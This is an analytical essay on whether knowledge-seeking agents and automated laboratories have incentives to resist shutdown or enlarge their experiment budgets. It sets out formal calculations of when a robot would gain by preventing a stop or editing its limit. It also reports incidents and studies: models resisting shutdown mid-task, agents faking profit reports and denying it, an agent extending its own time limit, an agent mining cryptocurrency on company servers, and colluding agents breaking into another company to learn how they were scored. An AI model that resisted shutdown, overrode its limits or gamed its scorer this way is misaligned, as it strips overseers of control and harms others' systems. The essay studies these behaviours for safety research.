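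The attempt may also fail, and if the stop then comes, the robot has used its only slot and learned nothing. Even when the stop is certain, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 72%. When the stop has a 60% chance, that threshold rises to 82%. Good security on the off switch can therefore remove the incentive to interfere without making interference impossible, as long as the robot's model reflects how well the switch is protected.

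The calculation so far assumes that the first result still counts after a stop. If the operator deletes the records, a stop reduces the total to zero, and testing first yields an expected total of only $(1-q)\times 0.862$ bits. Preventing the stop then becomes the better choice once the probability of a stop exceeds 0.14, instead of 0.36. Saving the results before every shutdown means that a shutdown reduces the total by less.

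An agent can take being stopped into account only if its model includes that possibility. In the interview, Orseau said that even an agent whose model places its mind outside the world can predict that an anvil will destroy its body, after which it will receive no information. But some formal agents leave the possibility out. Leike and Hutter give an example with two actions. After the first, the environment ends nine times in ten before producing anything, and otherwise it produces an observation that reveals which of two environments is real. After the second, the environment ends half the time, and otherwise it always produces the same uninformative observation.

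An entropy-seeking agent that uses the raw probabilities scores the informative action at 0.432 bits and the uninformative one at 0.5. It chooses the uninformative action because its score counts the chance of an ending as information. The standard remedy is to rescale the probabilities as if an observation always arrived. The scores then become 1 and 0, and the agent chooses the informative action. Rescaling also removes the chance of an ending from the calculation, so the agent accepts a 90% risk of one. In a longer run, it would have no reason to spend a step making an ending less likely.

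Once a robot with a perfect reader has identified the blocker, a stop doesn't reduce the information it gains, so it should not prevent the stop if doing so lowers its objective at all. With the 10% test, some uncertainty always remains. If a stop is due after the second test, the robot faces the same choice as when it decides whether to request a third. If prevention lowers the objective by 0.05 bits, the robot should prevent the stop only when the first two results disagree.

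Having nothing left to learn doesn't make an agent cooperative, however. In the maze experiments, the KL agent moved at random once its question was answered. A laboratory robot that also acted at random when no action would teach it more than another might disable its off switch by accident, with no incentive to do so. And an agent trying to learn about the whole world may never run out of things to learn, so stopping it would nearly always deprive it of information.

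Suppose that a second robot takes over the remaining two slots whenever the operator stops the first, and that the objective counts what the second one learns. Testing first then yields 0.862 bits whether or not the operator stops the first robot, while preventing the stop yields 0.742, so the first robot should never interfere. If the second robot takes over only half the time, the threshold doubles to about 0.73. If it always takes over but loses one slot, a stop reduces the total to 0.742 bits, and prevention can at best match testing first.

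All of this depends on whose knowledge the objective measures. If the score is the fall in uncertainty in the laboratory's shared records, the second robot's results count in full. If the score is the fall in the first robot's own uncertainty, results that arrive after its shutdown add nothing to the score, and the threshold returns to 0.36 even though the laboratory learns just as much.

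## Who sets the experiment budget in real automated laboratories

In most working systems, people set the experiment budget before the run starts. They give the program a fixed number of rounds, a cost for each experiment or a rule for when to stop. The program can plan around these but rarely has an action that changes them, so the access condition usually fails even when more experiments would be valuable. Systems that can write code, schedule instruments or message staff are harder cases.

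### Planning within a fixed number of steps

Deep adaptive design is a method for planning many steps ahead within a budget that the planner can't change. Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Design*, give a training program three inputs: a prior, a model of how results depend on the experiment, and the number of steps $T$. The program draws a possible truth from the prior, lets a neural network choose $T$ experiments one after another, and simulates their results. It then adjusts the network to increase

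$$\mathcal I_T(\pi) = \mathbb E\big[\log p(h_T \mid \theta, \pi) - \log p(h_T \mid \pi)\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the network's rule for choosing experiments and $h_T$ is the complete list of experiments and results. This is the total expected information gain over the run. The program repeats the cycle until it has used the computing time its programmers allowed, which is a second budget that people set.

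The number of steps affects what the network learns to do. Foster and colleagues illustrate this with the task of cutting a line twice into pieces as equal as possible. Choosing one cut at a time splits the line in half and then requires cutting one of the halves, while planning both cuts together places them at one third and two thirds.

In their largest test, the network had 30 measurements to locate two hidden signal sources. It gained at least about a fifth more information than a method that chose one step at a time. It made all 30 choices in under a twentieth of a second, while the one-step method needed about two and a half hours. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* explains that the network is fast because it goes straight from past data to the next experiment, without recalculating probabilities during the run.

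This network can return only a place to measure. In another test, about how people value delayed payments, it could return only a sum of money and a delay for the next of 20 questions. No output lengthens the run, and none did during training, so the network had no opportunity to learn that a run could be longer. Because experimenters may not know in advance how many experiments they will run, Foster and colleagues also tested the 30-step network on runs of other lengths, and it still beat the alternatives. The experimenters chose those lengths, and the network proposed measurements until they stopped asking.

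### Choosing experiments by cost

The objective of an early robot scientist included prices. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) describes a system built to work out what particular yeast genes do. The robot grew strains that each lacked one gene and added chemicals called metabolites to see which restored growth. Each hypothesis linked a missing gene to the enzyme it normally produces.

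The robot chose tests by the expected cost of the materials needed to narrow the hypotheses down to one. Sverchkov and Craven (2017), in *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, give the formula. Let $M$ be the remaining hypotheses, $E$ the available experiments, $C_e$ the cost of experiment $e$, and $P(e)$ the chance of a positive result. The expected cost is

$$EC(M,E) = \min_{e \in E}\Big[C_e + P(e)\,EC(M_{e+},E\setminus e) + \big(1-P(e)\big)\,EC(M_{e-},E\setminus e)\Big],$$

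where $M_{e+}$ and $M_{e-}$ are the hypotheses that survive a positive or negative result. The cost is zero once a single hypothesis remains. A University of Wisconsin–Madison account of the program shows the same stopping point, with a loop that runs while there is more than one hypothesis.

Under this objective, a less informative test can be the better choice. Suppose four hypotheses are equally likely. One test costs 10 units and checks a single hypothesis, while another costs 30 and divides the remaining hypotheses in half. The halving test has the higher expected information gain, 1 bit against 0.81. But finding the correct hypothesis by halving takes two tests and costs 60, while checking hypotheses one by one costs 22.5 on average, so the robot should do the latter.

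Calculating the exact expected cost would mean considering every possible sequence of experiments, so the robot approximated it. It took the price of the next test and added the average price of the other tests multiplied by an estimate of how many more it would need. That estimate came from the entropy of the remaining hypotheses, so the robot used entropy only to forecast spending.

Staff limited the robot to a maximum of five rounds of experiments, or ten days, because simulations suggested that it could solve most of the cases in that time. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* lists eight yeast strains and nine metabolites, and the robot could use the metabolites singly or in pairs. That allowed 360 experiments, which would have taken more than 180 days to run.

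More materials would still have been useful. Only nine of the 22 metabolites in the biological pathway were available. For five of the eight genes, the robot's target answer still listed two or more enzymes, because narrowing the list required metabolites it didn't have. An information score would have given those metabolites a positive value, but the robot couldn't act on that value because it could choose only among tests that used materials already supplied.

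Within those limits, according to King and colleagues, the method cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest test and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. In Robohub's *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science*, King recalled that the 2004 system had automated the individual steps of research but not the whole cycle.

His group's next robot, Adam, performed the full cycle. It was installed at the end of 2005, according to Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010) in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*. Adam could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, each typically lasting four days. It tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12. It had far more capacity than the earlier robot because engineers had built a larger machine, and people still had to supply its yeast strains and consumables.

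Adam also could not represent a bigger budget, because its model covered only the chemical reactions in yeast and not the grant that paid for the experiments. The model was narrow enough to leave out kinases, a class of proteins that regulate other proteins, and this omission led Adam to one incorrect conclusion.

### Disagreement between models

ATLAS, a system from Google DeepMind, chooses experiments for which its current models make different predictions. In *ATLAS*, Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2026) tested whether it could recover the learning rule used by each of several simulated subjects, which repeatedly chose between options and sometimes received a reward. In each cycle, ATLAS trained a set of small neural networks on the data so far, designed one experiment to tell them apart, ran it, and added the result to the data.

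For $K$ competing models, ATLAS scores an experiment as

$$\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\big(\ell_{ii}-\ell_{ij}\big),$$

where $\ell_{ij}$ is the average log-probability that model $j$ gives to behavior simulated from model $i$. The score is high when each model finds its own predictions much more likely than the others do. Éltető and colleagues use it to approximate expected information gain.

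The approximation changes how much a longer experiment is worth. With two equally likely models, an experiment can yield at most 1 bit about which is right. The disagreement score has no such ceiling, because each extra trial in a session adds to the difference in log-probability or leaves it unchanged. If ATLAS could choose the length of a session, the longest one available would always score highest. But the researchers fix the number of trials, and ATLAS controls only which choices would earn a reward on each trial.

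ATLAS doesn't plan beyond the next experiment either, so it fails the horizon condition as well as the access condition. Éltető and colleagues suggest training a later version to maximize the information gained over a whole sequence of experiments. That version would plan further ahead, but still none of its actions would add cycles.

ATLAS ran eight times on each of two subjects, for 100 cycles per run. Every run had recovered the correct structure of the learning rule by the end, while random experiments needed 1,000 cycles. In this setting, choosing better experiments helped as much as a tenfold increase in the experiment budget.

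### A program that can end its own run

ARIA, a British research funding agency, built Albert, a research agent based on language models. Albert runs experiments in simulated worlds to discover their invented laws of nature. A component called the Theorist proposes hypotheses and experiments, the Director chooses an experiment, and the Technician runs it on three to six simulated instruments (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026, *An AI Scientist Benchmark*).

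The Director can also end the run and submit a theory when it judges the theory complete. If it hasn't done so after 24 hours, the software prompts it for its best theory so far. Albert can therefore change its budget only by shortening the run.

The benchmark counts correct laws and subtracts nothing for time or incorrect guesses, so another experiment can't lower the score. An ideal maximizer therefore has no reason to end a run before it has found every law. Run times nevertheless differed considerably between models, so at least some runs must have ended before the limit. A language agent decides it has finished based on its instructions and its own judgement, which need not match the evaluators' scoring formula.

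ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) stresses that these are virtual worlds and that the results concern scientific search, not discovery in a real laboratory. An extra simulated experiment uses computing time but no reagents, and it doesn't keep anyone else waiting for an instrument.

### Two physical campaigns from 2026

In a physical laboratory, an agent has to share equipment with people. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) connected a language-model agent to an instrument that separates a chemical mixture and identifies its components by mass. The agent had to find which of 28 small reaction wells contained the most of a particular dye. Measuring each sample takes one injection.

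The agent helped set its own budget. An expert gave it the campaign's requirements, and it used them to draft limits on the method, the wells it could use and the number of injections. The expert then reviewed and approved the limits and separately switched on the agent's permission to run experiments. After that, the agent could work without approval for each injection, though the expert could stop it at any time.

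About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The agent chose the order of the wells and which measurements to repeat, and it used 20 of the 30 injections. Eleven wells had gone through the instrument individually before the campaign and didn't count towards the limit. The agent's longest period without a message from a researcher was almost eight and a half hours, during which it submitted 13 wells.

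Liu and colleagues later replayed the stored measurements to test the agent under different injection limits. The agent measured the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order, and it always identified that well when the limit was eight or more. Raising the limit from 8 to 28 would not have improved its answer on this plate, although the agent could not have predicted that in advance. The extra injections were still useful to the researcher who wanted every well measured, so the value of a larger budget depended on which of the two goals the agent was pursuing.

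*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes the other campaign, a search for aptamers, which are short strands of nucleic acid that bind to a chosen molecule. The search covered 4,405 sequenced designs across three main rounds and one supplementary pool. The agents analysed the raw data and designed the candidates for the next round, while human researchers ran the assays and returned the measurements. The agents therefore couldn't get another round of data unless the researchers carried it out.

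| System | What it optimizes | What it can choose | Who supplies time and materials | What ends a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep adaptive design | Total information gain over $T$ steps | The next experiment | Experimenters | Step $T$ |
| The 2004 robot scientist | Expected cost of reaching one hypothesis | Tests using supplied strains and metabolites | Laboratory staff | One remaining hypothesis, or five rounds |
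| ATLAS | Disagreement in the next experiment | Rewards in a simulated task | Researchers, who supply the computing | 100 cycles |
| Albert | Laws discovered, as its instructions ask | Experiments and when to submit | ARIA | The Director's decision, or 24 hours |
| Liu and colleagues' agent | Finding the well with the most product | Order of wells and repeat measurements | Researchers | Completion, the injection limit or a human stop |
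| The aptamer agents | Binding to the target | Sequences for the next round | Researchers, who run every assay | Staff do not run another round |

### The case for treating the budget as external

A system that can't change its experiment budget and has no model of its own funding has no incentive of this kind to act on, however well it plans. This argument assumes only that the system's actions don't affect the length of the run, so it holds even if more experiments would be useful.

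Suppose a run has a probability $p(T)$ of lasting $T$ steps, whichever plan the system follows. If plan $\pi$ gains $\mathcal I_T(\pi)$ bits in $T$ steps, a planner maximizes

$$\sum_T p(T)\,\mathcal I_T(\pi).$$

Longer runs may be worth much more than short ones, but no plan makes them more likely. This is also true for a more capable planner, because it searches the same set of plans, only more thoroughly.

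Such a planner can still account for the risk of being stopped, without gaining any influence over whether it is stopped. With three turns left, the robot with the faulty reader normally does best to clean it first. But if there is a 50% chance that the run will end after the first turn, cleaning first has an expected value of only 1 bit, while testing first has an expected value of 1.06 bits. The robot should then test first, so that it has at least one result if the run ends.

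In deep adaptive design, every simulated run has the same length, so nothing the network does during training can lengthen a run. Training therefore can't reinforce a habit of seeking longer runs, which was the worry raised on Arbital.

Many automated laboratories fit this description. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) defines a self-driving laboratory as one that selects, runs and analyses experiments "within a defined experimental domain". If that domain contains only combinations of temperatures and reagents, the system may find an excellent combination, but it will not find ways to get more equipment, such as persuading the head of the laboratory to buy another reactor.

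This is a stronger safeguard than an instruction to respect the budget because it doesn't depend on the system's goals. Even if the objective put an enormous value on extra experiments, the system would have the same list of actions. But the safeguard works only while the list and the effects of its actions remain as the designers intended, and changes in how the laboratory operates can make it fail without any change to the algorithm.

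### Budgets that respond to results

An automated system can influence its budget even if it has no explicit way to request a change. Laboratory managers often extend promising projects and close disappointing ones. If they do this while the system is running, the experiments it chooses can affect how long the run lasts.

Suppose a robot has two experiment slots to decide between two equally likely hypotheses. Its usual test has a 10% error rate. It also has an imaging test with a 20% error rate, which yields 0.278 bits on its own but produces striking pictures. The staff grant the robot an extra slot whenever they see one of these pictures.

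If the robot treats its budget as fixed, it runs the usual test twice and gains 0.742 bits. If it can predict the staff's reaction, it gains more by running the imaging test first and then the usual test twice, for a total of 0.804 bits. Both tests were on the approved list and count as experiments. The second plan scores higher only because starting with the weaker imaging test leads the staff to extend the run.

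In this example, the access condition holds as soon as the staff adopt their habit, whether or not the robot's designers know about it. The incentive then depends on the model condition, which is whether the system's model includes the staff's reaction. A simulator with a fixed number of steps would leave it out. A language model might guess it from texts in its training data about how researchers obtain funding. A system trained on many real campaigns could come to favor impressive tests because runs that included them lasted longer, even if it had no explicit model of the people.

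King argues that science suits AI partly because nature is honest, meaning that the physical world doesn't try to deceive the experimenter. Unlike an enzyme, the people who control the budget respond to how a system presents its work, so a system that affects its budget through them faces a different kind of problem from the one it was built to study.

Setting the number of rounds in advance removes this influence during a run, as it did in the 2004 yeast experiments, but not between runs if staff use the results to decide what to fund next. Laboratories also have good reasons to change plans midway, as the researcher did in Liu and colleagues' campaign. A rule against extensions would sometimes cut short a promising experiment to prevent an incentive that the system may not be able to represent.

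### Code, instrument schedules and supplies

It is harder to list everything an agent can access when the agent can write programs. In some early runs, Albert's agents could see files left over from previous attempts, and some tried to read them. The files contained results from experiments the agents hadn't run. Reading them would have had much the same effect as receiving a larger budget, even though the designers had given the agents only simulated instruments and no way to request more time.

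Rowstron and Chadha do not treat this as cheating in a moral sense. An old log is relevant evidence, and the agents' task was to find the answer. Rowstron and Chadha responded by isolating each run and restricting its memory. Until then, the agents' access had depended on file permissions as well as the list of instruments.

In a separate test of how agents use an experiment allowance, agents mixed 40 simulated compounds to make a good material, and each experiment after the first 15 reduced their score. When they could write code, agents using Google's Gemini 3.1 ran about 159 experiments on average, while those using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ran about 35. The Gemini agents found better materials on average but lost more points for extra experiments.

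These agents were spending their allowed budget, not increasing it. But the wide gap between them matters for the price condition. Both kinds of agent faced the same scoring rule, so the rule's penalty didn't by itself determine how many experiments a language agent would run. Some of the scripts also exceeded their time and memory limits, often because they generated hundreds of thousands of candidate mixtures. The sandbox cut them off, and Rowstron and Chadha attribute these failures to poor judgement about computing limits.

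An agent that schedules a laboratory's instruments can change its own capacity as part of its ordinary work. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory for making and reading nucleic acids that manages its own equipment and adapts its procedures to the state of each instrument. This kind of control is useful in a shared laboratory. A scheduler whose objective covers everyone's work should assign an idle sequencer to the next project, but one whose objective covers only the information gained by a single project has a reason to delay everyone else's samples.

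Liu and colleagues separate these roles. Their agent submits jobs to a service that runs them in the order they arrive, checks the instrument's status, and accepts only approved methods. The agent can't move its samples ahead of others in the queue. It might still benefit from submitting many jobs early to hold places, but the queue's maximum size and the campaign's injection limit restrict how many it can submit.

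An objective that favors low spending can favor a very expensive order if the robot is able to buy supplies. Suppose the 2004 robot could have bought the metabolites it lacked. For some genes, several hypotheses would still have remained after it had run every useful test with the supplied materials. The formula for expected cost has no option to stop with the question unresolved, so the expected cost in those cases would be infinite. Any purchase that let the robot finish would then lower the expected cost, as long as its price was finite.

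The nine available metabolites ranged in price from 10 to 9,375 units on Aberystwyth University's scale. A robot that chose the cheapest one whenever it could to save money would, by the same calculation, have chosen the most expensive one when nothing else would separate the last two hypotheses. The staff avoided this by limiting which metabolites were available and by accepting several enzymes as a satisfactory answer.

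### Asking for more runs and taking them

When a system openly requests more runs, the person in charge can see the request and refuse it, but when it takes extra runs, it changes or evades the limit without that person's decision. Laboratories have reason to treat these actions very differently. The inequality for a budget-changing action doesn't distinguish between them, because it compares only the resulting budgets and the costs of the actions.

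A request for more tests can help the staff who receive it. A third test is worth far more when the first two disagree, and staff may want to know about the disagreement before they give the instrument to somebody else. They can weigh the third test against other uses of the instrument, which the system's objective may leave out. An automated scientist that never reported that its budget was too small would be less useful.

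The request stops being open if the system misleads the people who decide. A system that falsely reported a disagreement to get the slot would still have asked permission, but the staff would be approving an experiment without knowing its value.

Refusing requests for more runs doesn't remove a planner's incentive to take them without permission. In the two-hypothesis example, a planner with two slots won't use one to request two more if the staff grant only half of such requests. But if it could use that slot to edit the limit directly, with a 90% chance of success, it would expect 0.829 bits, compared with 0.742 from running both tests. A planner whose objective contained only information would attempt the edit without asking the staff. A system's failure to request more runs is therefore weak evidence that it wouldn't try to change its limit.

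Frequent requests for more injections are weak evidence that an agent doesn't accept the researchers' limit. In Liu and colleagues' laboratory, the agent can message the researchers in a shared conversation window without using an injection. If requests carry no penalty and more injections would help, an agent that plans ahead has a reason to ask whenever there is any chance of approval. Its requests would take up some of the researchers' attention but would not give it anything they hadn't agreed to.

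The campaign log includes 12 automatic refusals in its first 52 minutes. One occurred when the agent tried to submit an injection before the researcher had enabled it to run experiments. Trying to use the instrument too early is not the same as seeking a larger allowance, but the refusal shows that the software enforced the researcher's permission regardless of what the agent proposed.

The increase from 20 injections to 30 bypassed the approval process. The researcher wanted the change, but the interface had no way to amend a campaign after approval, so the new limit was entered directly in the campaign record. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of their design. The software checks each injection against the limits in that record, so it can stop an agent from exceeding them only if the agent can't edit the record.

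## How language-model research agents have treated limits on time, compute and access

Developers train the language model behind a research agent to predict human writing, then train it further with rewards for completing tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests. How these agents respond to limits is evidence about whether capable research agents notice limits, connect them with their goals, and act to change them. It is not direct evidence about an information-gain objective, because the agents do not calculate expected information gain.

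Agents that can write and run code have many ways to change or get around a limit, unlike most programs in laboratories with fixed budgets. Since 2024, some have edited a time limit, avoided shutdowns, mined cryptocurrency on a company's processors and broken into another company's computers. People who have studied these cases disagree about the causes.

### Four explanations for the same action

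Suppose a chemist asks a language agent which of two hypotheses is true and allows it two tests. The results conflict. The agent opens a settings file, raises the limit to three, and runs another test.

The agent may have reasoned instrumentally, seeing that a third test would help answer the question, that the limit prevented one, and that it could edit the file. Alternatively, rewards for reaching an answer may have taught it a habit of removing obstacles. The instruction may have been unclear, and the agent took the limit for a default setting. Or the agent may have made an ordinary error, such as assuming the file controlled how many results to print.

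These explanations can both be true. Rewards for finishing tasks may have taught the agent to reason instrumentally, and an unclear instruction leaves more room for such reasoning.

The edit alone can't separate the explanations, because all four predict it. Investigators need observations on which they differ.

| Explanation | Change that should stop the behavior | Sign to look for in the record |
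|---|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning | Making the extra resource useless for the goal | Reasoning before the action that links the limit to the goal |
| Reward for task completion | Training without rewards for runs that got past a limit | The behavior becoming more common during training |
| Unclear instruction | Stating that the limit comes before the task | Doubt about what the user wants |
| Ordinary error | Explaining what the file or command does | A false belief about its effect, or an action that doesn't help |

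Experiments that make these changes give stronger evidence than the signs in the record, because an agent's written reasoning may leave out what determined its action.

### A research agent that extended its own time limit

In 2024, the Japanese company Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, a program that used language models to propose ideas in machine learning, run experiments and write papers for about $15 each. The company reported that the program "occasionally tries to increase its chance of success" in unexpected ways. In one run, it edited its code to restart the script, which then called itself endlessly. In another, its experiments hit a time limit, and it tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. It also used up storage by saving unnecessary checkpoints, which are copies of a partly trained network.

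Some commentators saw this as instrumental convergence in a real system, since the agent seemed to be acquiring time, storage and copies of itself to write its papers. A reader who went through the released code disputed that in an online discussion. The agent edited a file containing the experiment, which a separate program then ran. In the released version, the time limit is enforced by that separate program, which the agent can't edit. In the version shown in a Sakana AI screenshot, the limit seems to have been in the experiment file, among the lines the agent was supposed to change. The released prompts and code contained no instruction to leave the limit alone.

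The reader explained the relaunching script similarly. According to the prompt, "we" would run a certain command after each change, and the change had to use that command's format. The developers meant that an outside program would run the experiment, but an agent could easily have read this as a request to include the command in its code. The extra checkpoints were merely wasteful.

The case for instrumental reasoning is strongest for the time limit. In its notes, the agent recorded that a run had timed out after 7,200 seconds and proposed raising the limit as one remedy. This meets the model condition, because the agent represented the limit and connected it with the failed run. But if nobody had told the agent that the limit was a rule, raising it was an ordinary debugging step. Instrumental reasoning and an unclear instruction probably both contributed. An unclear instruction alone is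 a better explanation for the relaunching script, because an endless loop did not help finish a paper. Error is enough to explain the checkpoints. Rewards in the underlying models' training may have encouraged such quick fixes, but nobody has traced the edits to those rewards.

Another reader compared the agent to a junior engineer who raises a time limit to make a failing test pass because they misunderstand what the test is for. The same reader added that the motive hardly matters, since the agent gets around the limit either way. That is true of a single run, but the motive affects which remedy will work. A comment saying "do not change this" would stop the engineer, but not an agent that cared more about the extra time than about the comment.

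To settle the dispute, researchers would need the exact prompts and code from the original runs, but the screenshots match none of the released experiment logs. With the originals, they could run the agent many times with the limit unlabeled and many times with a label saying that only staff may change it. If the agent stopped editing the limit when it was labeled, the lack of a stated rule would be enough to explain the original edits.

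UBC's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026) summarizes a *Nature* paper about a later version of the AI Scientist, by researchers at Sakana AI, the University of British Columbia and two other institutions. The researchers built an automated reviewer to score the system's papers and found that the papers improved when the system used better models or more computing. More computing is therefore useful to an agent whose goal is a well-reviewed paper, so the value condition holds for that agent. The summary lists underdeveloped ideas and inaccurate citations among the system's limitations but does not discuss the edited time limit.

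In 2024, Sakana AI proposed running the program in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, as a remedy. This works by removing access, whichever explanation is right.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, tested whether language models would let an operator stop them before they had finished a task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the experiment. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, each model received a warning that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

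OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message also told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 episodes for each instruction. Their *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* argues that the models resisted because their instructions conflicted. The models had been told to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing, but not which mattered more.

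| Instruction about shutdown | Grok 4: answered further problems (Palisade) | Gemini 2.5 Pro: did anything except comply at once (Google DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Between 88% and 95% | 93% |
| Allow the shutdown | 72% | 16% |
| Allow it even if it interrupts the task | 67% | – |
| Put it before every other instruction | 2% | 0% |

The two columns measure different things. Palisade counted only successful resistance. Google DeepMind counted every response except running the command immediately, including trying to submit answers early, saving results and reading the shutdown script. The clearest instruction also told Gemini to keep running the command, because it had sometimes done nothing, treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. So some of its earlier failures to comply were ordinary errors.

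The researchers then told Gemini that the shutdown would wipe it and that a newer model would replace it. Gemini still complied in all 1,000 episodes. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 episodes under the clearest instruction, with or without this threat. The true failure rate could still be up to about 0.3% after 1,000 episodes without a failure, and up to about 0.6% after 500. Google DeepMind accepts that a larger sample or a modified test might produce some resistance.

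In a control experiment, the shutdown came after the models had submitted their answers, and all three complied every time. An ideal knowledge-seeker with nothing left to learn would also have no reason to resist, while a model that strongly valued its own survival would have as much reason to resist then as during the task. But the control does not show whether resistance during the task came from instrumental reasoning or an unclear instruction, because moving the shutdown to the end removed both the benefit of staying on and the conflict between the instructions.

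The clearest instruction removed the conflict, but staying on would still have let the models finish their problems. They complied anyway, which shows that a clear instruction can outweigh the benefit of continuing. The models may still have recognized that benefit.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that a model might recognize that avoiding shutdown would help with many goals and still give more weight to an explicit instruction. The commenter added that developers can't write a separate instruction for every harmful shortcut, and expected training on longer tasks to strengthen this kind of reasoning. One of the researchers replied that the results were explained by narrow instrumental convergence, in which a model in the middle of a task avoids shutdown because shutdown would interrupt that task. In general convergence, training would lead a model to preserve itself whenever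 it had the choice. The researcher did not rule out general convergence but no longer regarded this experiment as evidence for it. The commenter answered that the narrow reasoning was the original worry, because a model that applied it to more situations would end up seeking power in general.

The narrow kind is enough for an automated scientist, because none of the five conditions requires it to care about its survival or about resources in general.

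A result from Palisade's experiments complicates the explanation that models resist shutdown because their instructions are unclear. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which reports over 100,000 trials, found that most models became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers can put standing instructions that rank above the user's messages. If the models had only been unsure which instruction ranked higher, this should have made them resist less. They may have given more weight to an instruction's closeness to the task than to its formal rank. Google DeepMind also found that Palisade's clarified wording worked less well than its own in the same test, so small differences in wording can have a large effect.

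Palisade's researchers attribute the resistance mainly to something like a drive to complete tasks, which rewards in training could have produced. They don't claim that the models wanted to survive. To test whether rewards for finishing tasks caused the resistance, a developer could run the experiment with the same instructions on versions of one model saved at different stages of training. If they did, resistance should become more common at later stages.

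Thorstad gives further reasons for caution. The experiment used only one kind of task, in which continuing did no significant harm, and Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained after the models were told to allow shutdown. The shutdown also didn't depend on the models' results, as it may in a laboratory that closes disappointing projects. In a case study in *The Law of Stop*, agents managing finances and facing dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data and denied having done so.

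### A coding agent that mined cryptocurrency

An agent being trained at the Chinese company Alibaba began using company processors to mine cryptocurrency. *Goals Without Authors*, from the AI safety non-profit LawZero, treats this as an example of "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behavior that no designer specified.

*Let It Flow* (2025) is the developers' report on the agent, which they call ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across several runs, always during episodes in which the agent ran code, and the team found from the logs that the agent had started the actions that led to them. The agent had also opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer.

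No prompt asked for any of this, and the tasks didn't require it. The developers call the incidents "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools during reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. But they don't identify a goal that the mining served. An agent able to spend money could use it to rent more processors, for example, but the developers report no such purchase. Success on the coding tasks meant passing software tests, and owning cryptocurrency would not have helped the agent do that. The mining also took processors away from the agent's own training.

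The case therefore looks like resource acquisition but provides little evidence of instrumental reasoning. An unclear instruction is an even weaker explanation, because no ordinary reading of a coding task suggests mining cryptocurrency. Reinforcement learning could have contributed indirectly if the agent happened to mine during episodes that earned a reward for something else.

The agent could also have started the mining by mistake, by installing someone else's software for a task without knowing that it contained a hidden mining program. The logs would still record that the agent started the mining. The outside connection is harder to explain this way, because the developers write that the agent both set it up and used it.

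LawZero's explanation begins earlier in training. A model that learns to imitate human writing also learns to imitate people pursuing goals, including bad ones, and reinforcement learning then makes it act more consistently like an agent. This might explain why an agent would do something people do for profit, even though it was useless for the agent's task. However, LawZero adds no new evidence from the incident. It also says the incident occurred in a "real deployment", whereas the developers say it happened on the servers where they were training the agent.

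A few records could show which of these explanations is right. The commands and written reasoning from just before the mining began would show whether the agent chose to mine or ran a program that did so unexpectedly. If the account that received the coins belonged to a stranger, malicious software would be the most likely cause, but if the agent had created the account itself, that would suggest it planned to mine. The developers could also check whether mining became more frequent during training and whether it was more common in episodes that earned a reward.

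The developers responded by adding training tasks that contained hidden security risks, along with examples of an agent completing them safely. If such incidents stopped afterwards, that would show the training worked, but it wouldn't explain why the agent had mined cryptocurrency.

### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

The most detailed evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

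OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a test program through one specified flaw. The ExploitGym paper estimates that about 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into this way. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

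Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their scorer worked. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for another way to get a passing score. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had used the specified flaw, and they hoped to find data at Hugging Face showing how it did this. The investigators used AI agents to analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. According to this analysis, 97 were interested in information about the scorer or access to it, and this was the main motive for about 60. For about 30, the main motive was to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. Sixty-six showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login credentials, which is closer to the general resource-seeking that Omohundro predicted.

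Much of the agents' research was an attempt to defeat a check that they wrongly believed the scorer would run on their transcripts. As far as the investigators know, the scorer did not read transcripts, and the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had already obtained by a forbidden route.

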